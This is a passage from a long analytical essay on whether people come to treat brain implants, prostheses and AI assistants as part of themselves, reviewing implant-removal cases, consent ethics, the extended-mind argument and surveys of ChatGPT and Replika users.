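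Leggett had the implant for about three years, until NeuroVista ran out of funding in 2013 and surgeons removed the device. "They took away that part of me that I could rely on," she said in an MIT Technology Review article quoted by the blog jmason.ie (2024). She also said she had never again felt as safe or been as confident. When Kenneally visited her in January 2020 and asked about the device, Leggett began to cry.

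A single case like this can show that such a loss is possible, but not how often it happens. It is also weak evidence about the cause, because Leggett lost a useful warning system along with whatever part of herself it had become, had suffered from depression, and received no counselling after the trial. Gilbert first contacted her in 2015, two years after the removal, so her statement that the device became her was a recollection by someone already grieving for it. She said nobody had asked her about it before.

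Still, fear of seizures probably doesn't explain all of Leggett's grief. She learned to notice the funny, flip-floppy feeling that comes before a seizure, and she now takes medication when she has it. She is seizure-free. But she isn't always sure of the feeling and sometimes asks her husband what he thinks, so she may still miss having a signal she could trust. She also told Kenneally that she had gained something valuable from the device and would love to have another.

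Choice may also have mattered. Leggett got married while she had the implant, and she took off the receiver before walking down the aisle because it did not go with her dress. She felt she would be all right without it. She could evidently bear to be without the device for an afternoon, when she could put the receiver back on afterwards, but not to lose it for good.

### What other implant removals can tell us

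Finding out how common Leggett's experience is would require assessing many patients before and after removal, which researchers have rarely done. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications relevant to removing implants from the brain or spinal cord. Of these, 83 per cent mentioned medical complications, most often infection, as a reason for removal. Only seven treated identity as an integral part of the discussion, including the 2023 paper about Leggett. None reported a systematic psychological assessment of patients before and after removal.

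Seven may be an undercount, because the review excluded case reports and series with four or fewer patients, where personal accounts are likely to appear. In 44 of the publications, "explantation" could mean a repair, a new battery or a replacement device, and there is less reason to expect an identity crisis in someone who goes home with a working implant. It is hard to tell from the review whether Leggett is unusual or whether other patients felt the same and no one recorded it.

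Some patients in the review had other reasons to want their implants. Deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical pulses into the brain, treats Parkinson's disease, and a few patients had severe, even life-threatening crises after losing it. Vooijs and colleagues mistakenly describe Leggett's device as a stimulator too, but it only recorded, so her distress cannot have been a physical reaction to the end of stimulation.

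The review also describes a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Stimulation had not improved her symptoms, but she asked to continue because it made her happier. Kenneally describes another woman who became suicidal after receiving an implant for depression. Her doctors wanted to remove it, but she refused because she thought it might still help her. Both women had reasons to keep their implants that did not require feeling that the implants were part of them. A patient's resistance to removal is therefore poor evidence of incorporation unless someone asks why she is resisting.

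### Does an earlier agreement to removal still bind?

People who join an implant trial may sign a form agreeing that surgeons will remove the device at the end. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, ask whether this agreement still has the same moral force once the device has become part of the person. They call the difficulty the diachronic consent problem ("diachronic" means across time). By their definition it arises when three conditions hold together:

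- A person agrees to removal before she can know what it is like to live with the device.
- The implant then changes her sense of herself so much that her preferences, values or identity differ in morally relevant ways.
- Holding her to the agreement would cause a harm that she could not have fully appreciated when she made it.

Zhao and Lin argue that a patient's original consent doesn't settle whether removing the device is acceptable years later. They do not claim that this consent was invalid, since a patient can validly consent to the surgery, the data collection and even the planned end of the study.

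They also accept that changing a person is not enough, since childbirth and mastectomy can do that. In their view, long-term brain implants are special because they may combine a direct connection to the brain with lasting dependence and a feeling that the device is part of how one acts. The argument may not apply to short experiments, devices worn outside the body, or implants that keep feeling foreign, as Galvin's did.

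One objection is that people can bind their future selves. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders once he heard the Sirens, and a trial participant could likewise ask doctors to ignore a later change of heart. Zhao and Lin reply that medicine generally does not hold a competent adult to an advance directive she has since rejected. A participant who has lived with the device also knows something she didn't know when she signed.

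This reply seems right about the operation itself, but it makes incorporation less important than Zhao and Lin suggest, because a competent adult can ordinarily refuse surgery whether or not the implant feels like part of her. Incorporation would matter more to a claim that somebody else must keep the device working. The comparison with advance directives is little help with that claim, since a patient's change of mind can give a surgeon a reason to stop but does not by itself oblige a company to supply batteries.

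If a lead had broken or Leggett's implant had become infected, NeuroVista would not have been there to help. Vooijs and colleagues recount that she considered a second mortgage to keep the device but eventually consented to its removal. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, nevertheless call the removal non-voluntary. Both descriptions can be fair, since she agreed to the operation when the alternative was an implant nobody would maintain.

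Zhao and Lin argue that a research team that trains a patient to use a device, and watches her come to depend on it, takes on responsibilities that the original agreement did not cover, though not a duty to support the device forever. They want researchers to ask for consent again at set points, such as when the patient has gained reliable control of the device and when the trial nears its end. They also think patients should be able to leave a study without giving up the implant. If the implant has become part of the patient, she would keep it by default, unless this posed a serious health risk that doctors could not manage or no one could realistically support the device.

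They acknowledge that this policy has drawbacks. Old implants can cause infections, become obsolete or get in the way of newer ones, and someone has to pay for their upkeep. Vooijs and colleagues report another worry in the literature, that a duty of lifelong support might prevent some trials. This objection seems serious, because a rule obliging NeuroVista to support Leggett's implant for life might have kept her from receiving it.

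Gilbert, Ienca and Cook go further than Zhao and Lin by proposing, in Vooijs and colleagues' summary, that the law might treat the patient after implantation as a new "symbiotic" person whose separate consent is necessary for removal. Asking for consent again is sensible, but it doesn't require treating the patient as a new person. If the implant had literally made Leggett someone new, it would be unclear what became of her marriage and other commitments when she lost it.

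### When the maker stops supporting the device

Another approach is to ask who owns the implant. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, note that on many accounts an implant that works together with the brain becomes part of the person, like an organ. They argue that the traditional legal principle that nobody can own another person's body or its parts should apply to implants. They also ask who has the right to control how an implant works, which may matter more in practice, because a company can make a device useless without touching the patient.

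Second Sight, a company in California, sold retinal implants that gave some blind people a crude form of vision by sending images from a camera on a pair of glasses to electrodes in the eye. More than 350 people received one. The company stopped making its Argus II implant in 2019 and then ran into financial trouble, and users found it difficult or impossible to get repairs. They still had the electrodes in their eyes, but if the equipment outside the eye broke, they could lose their artificial vision even if they owned the implant outright.

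The episode is better evidence of dependence than of identity, because a person can be devastated to lose her sight again without ever having felt that the implant was part of her. But it shows that people can lose the use of a device without having it removed, which is also true when a developer withdraws an AI model.

### Why many people go without an artificial arm

*The benefits of sensation on the experience of a hand* (Graczyk, Gill and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research which found that about 21 per cent of adults with upper-limb loss use no prosthesis. This is at best a rough guide to how many people abandon a prosthesis, because it does not separate those who gave one up from those who never had one. About 85 per cent of those who reject prostheses name the lack of sensation as a factor.

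This may mean that people give up artificial arms because the arms never come to feel like real ones, but they might do so simply because an arm without sensation is a poor tool. A person who cannot feel how hard her artificial hand is gripping has to watch it, and may drop a glass or crush a paper cup if she looks away.

Graczyk and colleagues studied two men with electrodes on the nerves of their arms, which let them feel touch through sensors on an artificial hand. The men used the hand at home with the sensation off, then on, then off again. The researchers concluded from diaries and interviews that sensation made the hand feel more like part of the men's bodies, gave them more confidence, and let them pay less attention to the hand. All three effects could make someone keep a prosthesis, but only the first is incorporation, and the study cannot separate them. Both men already wore a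 prosthesis for eight to 12 hours a day, so we cannot learn much from them about why other people stop wearing one.

People probably don't quit using a prosthesis because their brains fail to represent it like a hand, since Maimon-Mor and Makin found no link between such representation and use. Whether people feel that the prosthesis is part of themselves could still matter, but that feeling may result from regular use rather than cause it, as it may have among the users Gouzien and colleagues questioned.

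People who choose to give up a prosthesis have usually decided that it isn't worth the trouble, so their experience doesn't show that losing an incorporated device is harmless. Leggett, by contrast, lost a device that worked and that she wanted to keep. To learn whether incorporation makes a loss worse, researchers would have to compare people who lost equally useful devices against their will, and ask them how they felt about the devices beforehand.

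## Do people take AI assistants into their sense of self?

Leggett's electrodes were inside her skull, but on one well-known philosophical view, a device outside the skull can be part of a person's mind. Whether the person feels that the device is part of her is a separate question. It is harder to answer than it looks, because the usual questionnaires barely distinguish an extension of the self from a good friend.

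### The notebook argument

In a 1998 article, "The Extended Mind", the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address there before setting off. Most of us would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that we should say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because it does for him what memory does for her. In their view, the notebook being outside his head is no reason to treat him differently.

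They did not think that every handy source of information was part of its user's mind. Three features of Otto's case mattered:

- Availability: the notebook is always to hand, and he can easily find what he needs in it.
- Reliance: he uses it constantly, and seldom acts without it when it might help.
- Automatic endorsement: when he finds an entry, he believes it straight away.

They also considered a fourth condition, that Otto had consciously accepted the information earlier, but were less sure it was necessary.

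Anyone with ChatGPT on her phone meets the first condition, and a heavy user may well meet the second. A user who opens the source to check an answer does not meet the third, because she accepts that the assistant might be wrong, which is not how Otto treats his notebook. So the users who check least have the best claim to an extended mind. The fourth condition, if it is one, would exclude most of what an assistant produces, since its answers are usually new to the user. The details it has saved about her and the instructions she wrote for it look much more like Otto's notebook.

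The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think the argument confuses what a mind depends on with what it consists of. A reader depends on her lamp, but the lamp is not part of her eyesight. Clark and Chalmers can reply that their argument relies on the notebook's role, not just on Otto's dependence on it. But much then depends on how closely that role has to match the role of memory, and an assistant matches it less well than a notebook does, since the assistant may give a different answer tomorrow or make one up.

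In 2025, Clark applied the idea to generative AI in his article "Extending Minds with Generative AI". He compared current worries about AI with Plato's worry about writing, and argued that people have always built thinking systems that are only partly biological. He also wanted people to get better at judging what to trust and when. This advice is in some tension with automatic endorsement, although a user could do both by testing an assistant on one kind of question and then relying on it for that kind.

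In 2019, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed a more practical category, "AI extenders", for AI that is coupled to a person's thinking and improves it, as distinct from AI that works on its own. A person who loses an extender loses its benefit and may even end up worse off than before she had it, for instance because a skill has faded.

This definition does not mention feelings. A spreadsheet program could be an extender for the accountant who detests it, and another user could believe that a chatbot was part of her even if it met none of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. People can also mistake what a machine knows for what they know themselves, without having any view on where their minds end. To predict how a user will react to criticism of her assistant, or to its retirement, we probably need to know how she feels about it, which we can't learn from a theory of what minds are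 made of.

### What the questionnaires ask

The simplest measure is the overlapping-circles scale, or Inclusion of Other in the Self, which the psychologist Arthur Aron and his colleagues introduced in 1992 to measure closeness between people. People describe a relationship by choosing from seven pairs of circles, labelled "self" and "other", that range from separate to almost completely overlapping. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) adapted the scale for chatbots by asking users which pair "best represents how connected you are to" ChatGPT or Replika, an app that its maker sells mainly as a companion. They reported the answers as "similarity to user". But connection, similarity and being part of someone are different things. A woman can be close to a sister who is nothing like her, and she doesn't usually think of her sister's abilities as her own. Attachment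 to a chatbot would therefore produce a high score even if the user didn't see the chatbot as part of themselves.

In information systems research, Michelle Carter and Varun Grover proposed the concept of IT identity in 2015 to describe the extent to which someone regards using a technology as integral to their sense of self. Its three parts are dependence, emotional energy and relatedness. *Beyond the Prompt* (Godinho, Oliveira and Neves, 2026) measured them in ChatGPT users with statements that all began "Thinking about myself with ChatGPT" and continued, for example, "I am dependent on ChatGPT", "I feel energized" or "I am connected with ChatGPT". The opening words direct attention to the self, but someone could agree with the first two statements without seeing ChatGPT as part of themselves, just as a commuter can depend on her train or a coffee drinker can feel energized by coffee. The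 third statement has the same problem as the circles.

Psychological ownership can be measured with a workplace scale that Linn Van Dyne and Jon Pierce published in 2004. It includes the statement "This is MY organization", and researchers can replace the organization with an essay or a goal. Such scales cannot show whether people regard something as a possession or as part of themselves. Like Bergh and Vassar's questions about code, they are also usually about the output, not the assistant.

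None of these three measures covers everything a better questionnaire would. Such a questionnaire would ask whether a user counts the assistant's abilities when she lists her own, and whether its mistakes feel like hers. It would ask separately whether the assistant seems like someone else, how fond of it she is, and how much she uses it.

### What users report

Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, who had all used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. On the circles, ChatGPT averaged 3.47 and Replika 4.87. Replika users also gave much higher ratings for love (6.61 against 2.44), but the two groups trusted their chatbots about equally to perform tasks. This pattern looks more like attachment than self-extension in the narrow sense. If the circles measured self-extension, we might expect the assistant that people use for their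 work to score at least as high as the companion.

People who chose circles that overlapped more tended to see AI in general as less of a threat. The correlations were modest (−0.25 for ChatGPT users and −0.32 for Replika users), and they do not show which came first.

Manoli and colleagues interviewed 15 Replika users and 15 ChatGPT users. Fourteen of the Replika users mainly wanted companionship, and 13 of the ChatGPT users treated it chiefly as a productivity tool or personal assistant. One ChatGPT user called it a more advanced and specialized Google. Another, a 23-year-old student, doubted that ChatGPT was alive but said that deleting the app would feel like "killing it", a feeling that fits a separate being better than a part of oneself. A 32-year-old woman had begun by using ChatGPT for her studies, came to rely on it for everything, and felt she could no longer think on her own. Her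 dependence sounds like the worst case of Hernández-Orallo and Vold's extender, but she doesn't seem to regard ChatGPT's thinking as her own.

A 71-year-old Replika user may have come closest of them all to describing a merger when he said that AI could offer to be "the other half of you". He considered this dangerous because a relationship without negotiation doesn't help a person grow. "Everything about her echoes everything from you," he said, still calling the chatbot "her".

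*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is an ethnography of 51 daily AI users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The researchers collected video diaries and interviewed people at home or at work in 2025. They used "agency" to mean a person's ability to shape her life, which is broader than the sense of agency a driver has towards a car. Most participants thought AI had increased their agency. Rhonda, a business owner, said that AI was "bringing out a version of me that I need to be". This resembles Patient 6, who found herself with her implant, but Rhonda could have said the same about a good teacher. Another participant, Angela, called her chatbot her advisor and her "big sister", and said that a former best friend "used to be my ChatGPT".

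Participants who lacked confidence in their own judgement tended to take the AI's performance as a reflection on themselves. This looks more like self-extension, since we would expect it of people who counted the AI as part of them. But the example Beacock and colleagues give suggests otherwise. Lila got stuck revising work emails with ChatGPT, berated herself for wasting time, and believed that whatever it produced was much better than anything she could write. She could hardly have compared herself unfavourably with ChatGPT if she regarded its abilities as her own. More confident participants were more detached. Teddy, a salesman, switched to a rival chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck, and Nathan, a teacher, regarded AI strictly as a tool.

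The study cannot establish how typical this is, because the researchers deliberately recruited people who had built AI into their lives. Google, which sells a chatbot, funded the study and employs several of its authors.

Godinho and colleagues surveyed a larger sample of 312 people, with an average age of 26, recruited through social media and online forums. They concluded that ChatGPT users form identities around it, but the average scores for dependence (3.72), emotional energy (3.65) and relatedness (3.52) were all below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. People who scored higher were more likely to plan to use ChatGPT more. They also tended to use it in more areas of life, enjoy it more and find it more useful for work, so the score is hard to separate from being a keen user. Emotional energy and relatedness were also very closely correlated (0.81), so people who said they felt connected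 with ChatGPT may have been expressing little more than enthusiasm for it.

### Growing more like the chatbot

Questionnaires like these depend on people knowing how they relate to an assistant. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for a change that people might not notice. Ninety-two Americans rated how well 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100 per cent, then chatted with GPT-4o for five to 15 minutes and rated themselves again. Half talked about personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and half about impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged the results.

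For each person, the researchers added up the differences between the self-ratings and the model's ratings across all 20 traits. After personal conversations, this total fell from 4.19 to 3.83, meaning people described themselves as slightly more like GPT-4o. After impersonal conversations, it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not statistically significant. Longer conversations were associated with larger shifts. Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics, 33 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

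The effect is small. A fall of 0.36 spread over 20 traits is less than two percentage points per trait, and Li and colleagues describe it as a short-term shift. Everyone in the experiment chatted with the AI, so we don't know whether writing about the same personal topics in a diary or discussing them with a stranger would have had the same effect. Talking about their hopes to any pleasant listener might make people rate themselves more favorably, which would bring them closer to the chatbot's favorable self-ratings.

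Even if GPT-4o did cause the shift, the experiment is better evidence that an assistant can influence a person's idea of herself than that it can become part of that idea. People can become more like something without treating it as part of themselves, as friends do when they grow alike over the years.

### How researchers have framed the question

The evidence is thin partly because researchers have seldom looked for self-extension. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and the self, covers 102 papers on human-computer interaction published between 2013 and July 2025, nearly 70 per cent of them in the last two years of that period. It sorts the papers by how they portray AI's relationship to the user, and a paper can fall into more than one category. It counts 88 papers that portray AI as a collaborative partner, 69 as a bounded tool, 54 as a mirror for self-reflection and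 only 24 as an extension of the person.

Even 24 is too high a count for research on self-extension as defined here, because the review defines an extension as an AI that speaks or acts for someone in front of others. The examples include help with college application essays, simulations of dead people, and tools for answering hate speech online. Some people who were asked about the hate speech tools wanted one that would write "EXACTLY LIKE I WOULD", but a person could want the same from a ghostwriter without feeling that the two of them had merged. The review classifies AI that extends a user's reasoning as a tool, so Otto's notebook would probably have been among the 69.

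The counts also describe how researchers think about AI, which may differ from how users experience it. One author did most of the coding, and the team did not calculate how often independent coders would have agreed. *AI-Mediated Self* also proposes a spectrum from "separated" to "merged", based on the overlapping circles, but nobody has yet used it to measure anything. The paper found little research on the merged end.

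The review mentions a study in which people received messages from an AI version of their future selves. People experienced the messages as representations of themselves when they came as letters, but often perceived the AI as a friend or counsellor when it was a chatbot. Conversation may itself make an assistant seem like somebody else. If so, people are less likely to extend their sense of self to chatbots than to software that completes their sentences.

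### People often disown what AI writes

People often don't feel that an AI's work is their own, though we might expect them to if they readily took AI into their sense of self. In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), 470 people reflected on the past year. Some then wrote three personal goals, while others received three that a language model had written from their reflections. The model's goals were much better formed by the usual criteria (specific, measurable and so on), but people felt 1.38 standard deviations less ownership of them. Two weeks later, 72.8 per cent of those who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6 per cent of those who had received the model's. The gap in ownership was largest among people with little confidence in their own abilities.

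Earlier studies of AI-written text found something similar. According to Chi and colleagues, Draxler and colleagues reported in 2024 that people often did not think they had authored AI-generated text, but did not publicly credit the AI either. A person's name on an essay is therefore weak evidence that they feel they wrote it. The same research found that people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, and another study found that writing longer and more detailed prompts also increased this feeling.

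People disown AI versions of their feelings as well as their goals. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues asked 28 people, 27 of them graduate students, to write about something stressful. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person and framed it more constructively. Afterwards, 78.6 per cent of participants felt less ownership of the text, by an average of 1.93 points on a five-point scale, and 67.9 per cent thought the new version was less true to who they currently were. One complained that it had smoothed over "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep".

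Yet some of the same people came close to describing incorporation. One said the rewritten thoughts seemed to be "really coming from me", and another said they "feel like a part of me", although she wanted her writing to keep her original emotions. A little over half found the rewritten version closer to the person they wanted to be. Yang and colleagues think the first-person wording made the suggestions easier to absorb, which fits the contrast between letters and chatbots. A person can apparently reject a text as a description of her feelings and still adopt a thought from it.

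These results are evidence against the idea that people automatically absorb whatever AI writes for them, but they are less informative about someone who has used the same assistant for two years. The participants received a finished text from an unfamiliar system, and Yang and colleagues compared it with something the participants had just written themselves, so some loss of ownership was almost inevitable in that study. Researchers could test whether long-term users differ by asking them how they feel about their own assistants, then repeating the goals experiment with those assistants.

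### How common is it?

No one seems to have estimated how many users count an assistant as part of themselves. Both surveys reported averages and recruited people who were easy to find online, and the ethnography deliberately recruited keen users. The experiments reported percentages for other things, such as how many people noticed a change in themselves or felt less ownership of a text. A reliable estimate would need a representative sample of users and questions that separate self-extension from fondness and reliance.

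Until someone does that, the best guess is that only a minority of users have this experience. Participants in Godinho and colleagues' study averaged below the midpoint even on statements that people who were merely enthusiastic about ChatGPT or used it heavily would accept. Presumably far fewer would accept a stricter statement, such as that ChatGPT's abilities are their own. But with an average near the middle, many participants could still have scored well above it, and even one in a hundred ChatGPT users would be millions of people.

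## What do tools and limbs predict about assistants, and where does the comparison fail?

If only a minority of users see an assistant as part of themselves, a survey of all users could easily miss how that minority behaves, so it helps to work out in advance what to look for. The predictions below are inferences from research on tools, limbs, implants and attachment, not findings about AI users.

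### Three accounts of the relation

The philosopher Don Ihde described several ways people relate to technology. As *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) summarizes them, people see the world through some devices, such as glasses, and treat others, such as cash machines, as a kind of separate party to negotiate with. Both relationships have been proposed as models for AI, and research on prostheses suggests a third.

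The limb account holds that a user comes to count the assistant's abilities as her own. *What is it like to use a BCI?* (Kögel, Jox and Friedrich, 2020) provides some of the best support for it. The paper reports interviews with nine people who had tried brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn brain signals into commands for a computer or a robotic arm. One, Nicole, said of the robotic arm that "it became my arm", in a passage that Zhao and Lin quote. Another, Walter, "got cross with" himself after a wrong command because he thought he had not concentrated properly. The account predicts that someone who related to an assistant this way would seldom question its output, would take its errors as her own, and would feel its loss as the loss of an ability.

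On the separate-category account, a practised user treats the assistant as neither part of herself nor another person. This extends Maimon-Mor and Makin's finding that prosthesis users' brains represent prostheses separately from both hands and tools. They compare their finding with a study of people who had played a Pokémon video game as children, whose brains distinguished Pokémon more clearly from similar things. Those players presumably didn't think of Pokémon as part of themselves, so a separate category may reflect only expertise. *Vibe-Creation* (2026) takes a related position, arguing on philosophical grounds that none of Ihde's relations fits generative AI. But that is mostly a claim about what AI isn't, and it yields few predictions unless we add that users learn the assistant's particular strengths and faults.

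The companion account says that the user is attached to the assistant as another being. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI. One woman had feared she would "lose him to the edicts of the platform". But she also spoke of "a kind of spiritual symbiosis" with him, so one person may fit more than one account.

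### What each account predicts

| Event | Limb account | Separate-category account | Companion account | Where the accounts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Seldom checks, whatever the task | Checks the kinds of task where it has failed before | Checks as she would a friend of the same reliability | Whether checking follows the assistant's record |
| Criticism of the model | Feels criticised herself | Treats it as information about a product | Feels indignant on the model's behalf | Whether reassurance about her own skill helps |
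| Update | Is clumsy at first, then adapts if the abilities remain | Tests it again and relearns its faults | Is upset if its character changes, even if it works better | How she takes a more capable model with a different manner |
| Retirement | Feels less able until she has mastered an equal replacement | Moves to another model with some inconvenience | Grieves for that model, whatever replaces it | Whether an equal replacement ends the distress |

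All three accounts allow for complaints after an update or a retirement, so we can't tell which is right by counting complaints. The limb and separate-category accounts also make nearly the same predictions about a retirement once the user has mastered a good replacement. The main difference is that only the limb account predicts she will feel diminished before then.

### A translator with one assistant

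Translators are a useful test case because many already draft with AI and, unlike most users, are trained to judge the result. Mao and Zheng interviewed 41 translators and surveyed 268 for *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?* (2025). They report that 83 per cent used generative AI for drafting.

Suppose Ines translates German contracts into English and has drafted with the same assistant for two years. A contract gives a tenant ten working days to reply, but the assistant's draft, which reads well in English, gives "ten days". If the assistant is like a limb to her, she polishes the draft as her own and doesn't go back to the German. When the client finds the error, she thinks she mistranslated the clause. If she puts the assistant in a category of its own, she knows it often gets deadlines wrong and compares every number with the original. If she sees it as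 a companion, whether she checks the draft depends on how reliable she thinks the assistant is, and her fondness for it is little help in predicting whether she will.

Suppose a speaker at a conference says that the model is bad at legal German. On the limb account, Ines takes this as criticism of her own German, and a compliment on her last contract would soothe her. On the companion account, the compliment wouldn't help, because she feels the speaker has been unfair to someone else. On the separate-category account, she may well agree with the speaker and give the deadlines as an example.

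That autumn the developer updates the model, which now makes fewer mistakes but has a drier tone and no longer asks about her day. If she treated the assistant like a limb, she works awkwardly for a while, as people do with new glasses, and then stops noticing the change. If she treated it as a companion, she misses the old tone and the questions, and better drafts don't make up for them. A user who put assistants in a category of their own would go back to her list of the model's faults and check which still applied.

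A year later the developer retires the model and offers an equally capable one. Zhao and Lin write that losing an interface that is merely a tool matters no more than replacing a broken keyboard. The separate-category account predicts a slightly greater loss, because Ines's knowledge of the old model's faults is now useless. On the limb account, she feels like a worse translator, but most of that feeling should fade once she learns to use the replacement. On the companion account, the replacement is a stranger, and Ines might be comforted to hear that programmers can still run the old model. That news should mean little to her on the limb account, because what she has lost is an ability.

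Translators don't obviously behave as the limb account predicts. Some of Mao and Zheng's interviewees refused to take intellectual credit for what AI had written. One called translators who used AI "translators with wings", which sounds like the limb account. But "word babysitters" also came up, and both phrases describe a job more than a relation to a machine. The survey offered assistant, collaborator and guide as descriptions of the AI, so it could not have detected people who saw it as part of themselves.

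Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, interviewed 19 professional translators and found widespread distrust of AI tools. A legal translator compared drafting with AI to boiling something on the stove, because "you can't turn your back to it". People don't watch their own hands that way. But this translator refused to use language models for translation because of confidentiality, so the remark is poor evidence of how closely someone would watch the tool after two years of daily drafting with it.

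### Its mistakes may reach nobody

A woman who reaches for a cup and misses sees and feels that she has missed. People using brain-computer interfaces got similar feedback. Walter could judge each command by "whether the screen displays what I commanded to display". Ines gets no comparable feedback when her draft leaves out the word "working".

Smooth prose can even hide the problem. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) reports that awkward language tends to lower people's trust in a machine translation more than meaning errors do, although meaning errors can mislead them more. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) reports more mixed results for lay users: they became less willing to reuse a translation tool after harmless fluency errors and after meaning errors that had an impact, but not after harmless meaning errors.

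Fluency isn't a good sign that the meaning has survived, either. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) used software to score 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels. Paragraphs that read more like original writing tended to be less faithful, whether translated by humans or by Google Translate. The pattern was weaker, and often not statistically significant, for a newer language model.

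Asking a model to look for errors may not help much either. In *M-GATE* (2026), models were near chance at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, and they missed errors more often than they flagged correct sentences. This was a test of grammar, so we can't infer from it whether a second model would have caught the missing word.

The limb account's prediction that users seldom check still holds despite this difference, but the comparison shouldn't reassure us. People can safely leave their hands unsupervised because they soon notice a mistake, whereas Ines could repeat the same mistake for two years.

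The difference also weakens the separate-category account. Ines can learn that the assistant is careless with deadlines only by catching its mistakes. A user who never checked could be just as sure of the assistant's faults and be wrong about them. We should therefore expect users to check the right things mainly where errors come to light anyway, as when a program crashes.

### It can change what its user meant

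When a robotic arm goes left instead of right, its user still knows she wanted it to go right. An assistant, however, can change what its user intends. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites research in which language models that favoured certain viewpoints subtly shaped what people wrote with them. If a German clause is ambiguous and the assistant's draft reflects only one reading, Ines may come to believe that the clause means this, and then conclude that the draft matches her intention.

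This weakens one of the main parallels with brain-computer interfaces. Kögel and colleagues found that users felt they were the agent when the output matched their intention. With an assistant, the two may match because the output has changed what the user intended, so the feeling of "that's just what I meant" is weaker evidence that the user was in control.

Persuasion also complicates the predictions about criticism because an assistant, unlike a hand, can supply a defence of itself if its user asks for one. The woman who feared losing her AI partner said he had assured her that "no ill conclusion could befall us". The limb and companion accounts can still predict that users will defend a model, but before crediting either account, researchers would need to rule out that the users were repeating arguments the model had given them.

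### It answers in words

Whether a device feels like part of the body seems to depend a good deal on how it moves. In *Body ownership and agency altered by an electromyographically controlled robotic arm*, 15 able-bodied people and three amputees controlled a robotic arm with their wrist muscles. They felt more ownership of the arm when it bent in the same direction as the wrist than when it bent the opposite way. An assistant does not move with its user, so it may never meet the condition that a tool's action match the user's movement. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that a keyboard can become a transparent extension of the body, while people who talk to an AI compose with it rather than through it. By that reasoning, Ines's keyboard is more like a limb than her assistant is.

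An experiment with an arm that moved by itself suggests that the match need not be exact. In *Movement speed of an autonomous prosthetic limb shapes embodiment*, Hapuarachchi, Inoue and colleagues (2026) put 19 male students in virtual reality, where each saw a body with a robotic left forearm. A brace kept the real elbow straight. The students moved the upper arm towards a target, and once the elbow was close enough, the virtual forearm bent towards the target on its own, taking between 125 milliseconds and four seconds. The students reported more ownership and agency when this movement took half a second or one second than when it took 125 milliseconds or four seconds.

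The students could always see the target, so they knew where the arm would go. Software that finishes a sentence Ines already has in mind is closer to this situation than an assistant that drafts a whole contract. But the students never bent the forearm themselves in any condition, so we can't tell from the experiment how much ownership they lost because the arm acted alone.

So we have little reason to expect an assistant to change anyone's body schema or to feel like a body part. The predictions in the table's limb column don't depend on either, because they concern self-extension, which does not require movement. But the evidence for them is now much weaker, because the grabber and rubber-hand experiments no longer support them. What remains is mainly interviews with a handful of people who used implants or brain-computer interfaces.

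### A company can change it remotely

Arms change with age and injury, but a company can change an assistant overnight. The limb account predicts that practice will repair the damage done by an update, which seems plausible if updates are rare. If updates come faster than users can adapt, fewer people will probably come to treat an assistant as part of themselves. Ines may have used several models during those two years with "one assistant".

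An update could also weaken incorporation without making any answers worse. When Hapuarachchi and colleagues changed only the speed of a virtual arm, it felt less like the students' own. A change in an assistant's pace or manner might have the same effect, though a result about a forearm may not carry over to a chatbot. Change fits the companion account more easily, since friends change too, but changes in a friend's character don't usually depend on when a company releases an update.

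### What would count against each account

One way to test the limb account is to ask long-term users who was to blame for an error. If people who say that the assistant is part of them still blame it, that is strong evidence against the account. Self-blame would be weaker evidence in its favour, because the user may actually be at fault. A vague request can produce a bad draft, and concentration did affect the brain-computer interfaces. Wolfgang, another of Kögel and colleagues' interviewees, first blamed his concentration and then wondered whether the measuring had been at fault. The test should therefore use errors that the user could not have caused.

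The limb account could still hold even if users can tell their own contribution from the assistant's. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), seven people who had used an AI writing assistant put their own share at roughly 75 to 85 per cent. One of them said that the assistant had helped formulate most of the words, but the experiences were hers. *AI-Mediated Self* would call such users "coordinated" and reserve "merged" for people who can no longer separate their thoughts from the AI's suggestions. That criterion is too strict for the limb comparison, because a pianist can tell which hand played a wrong note even though both hands are part of her.

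The separate-category account would be less plausible if experienced users who had seen many errors were no better than beginners at choosing what to check, or if they described assistants just as they describe colleagues or ordinary software. Prosthesis users grouped hooks with cosmetic hands, so experienced AI users should group different assistants together, even ones that look and sound unalike.

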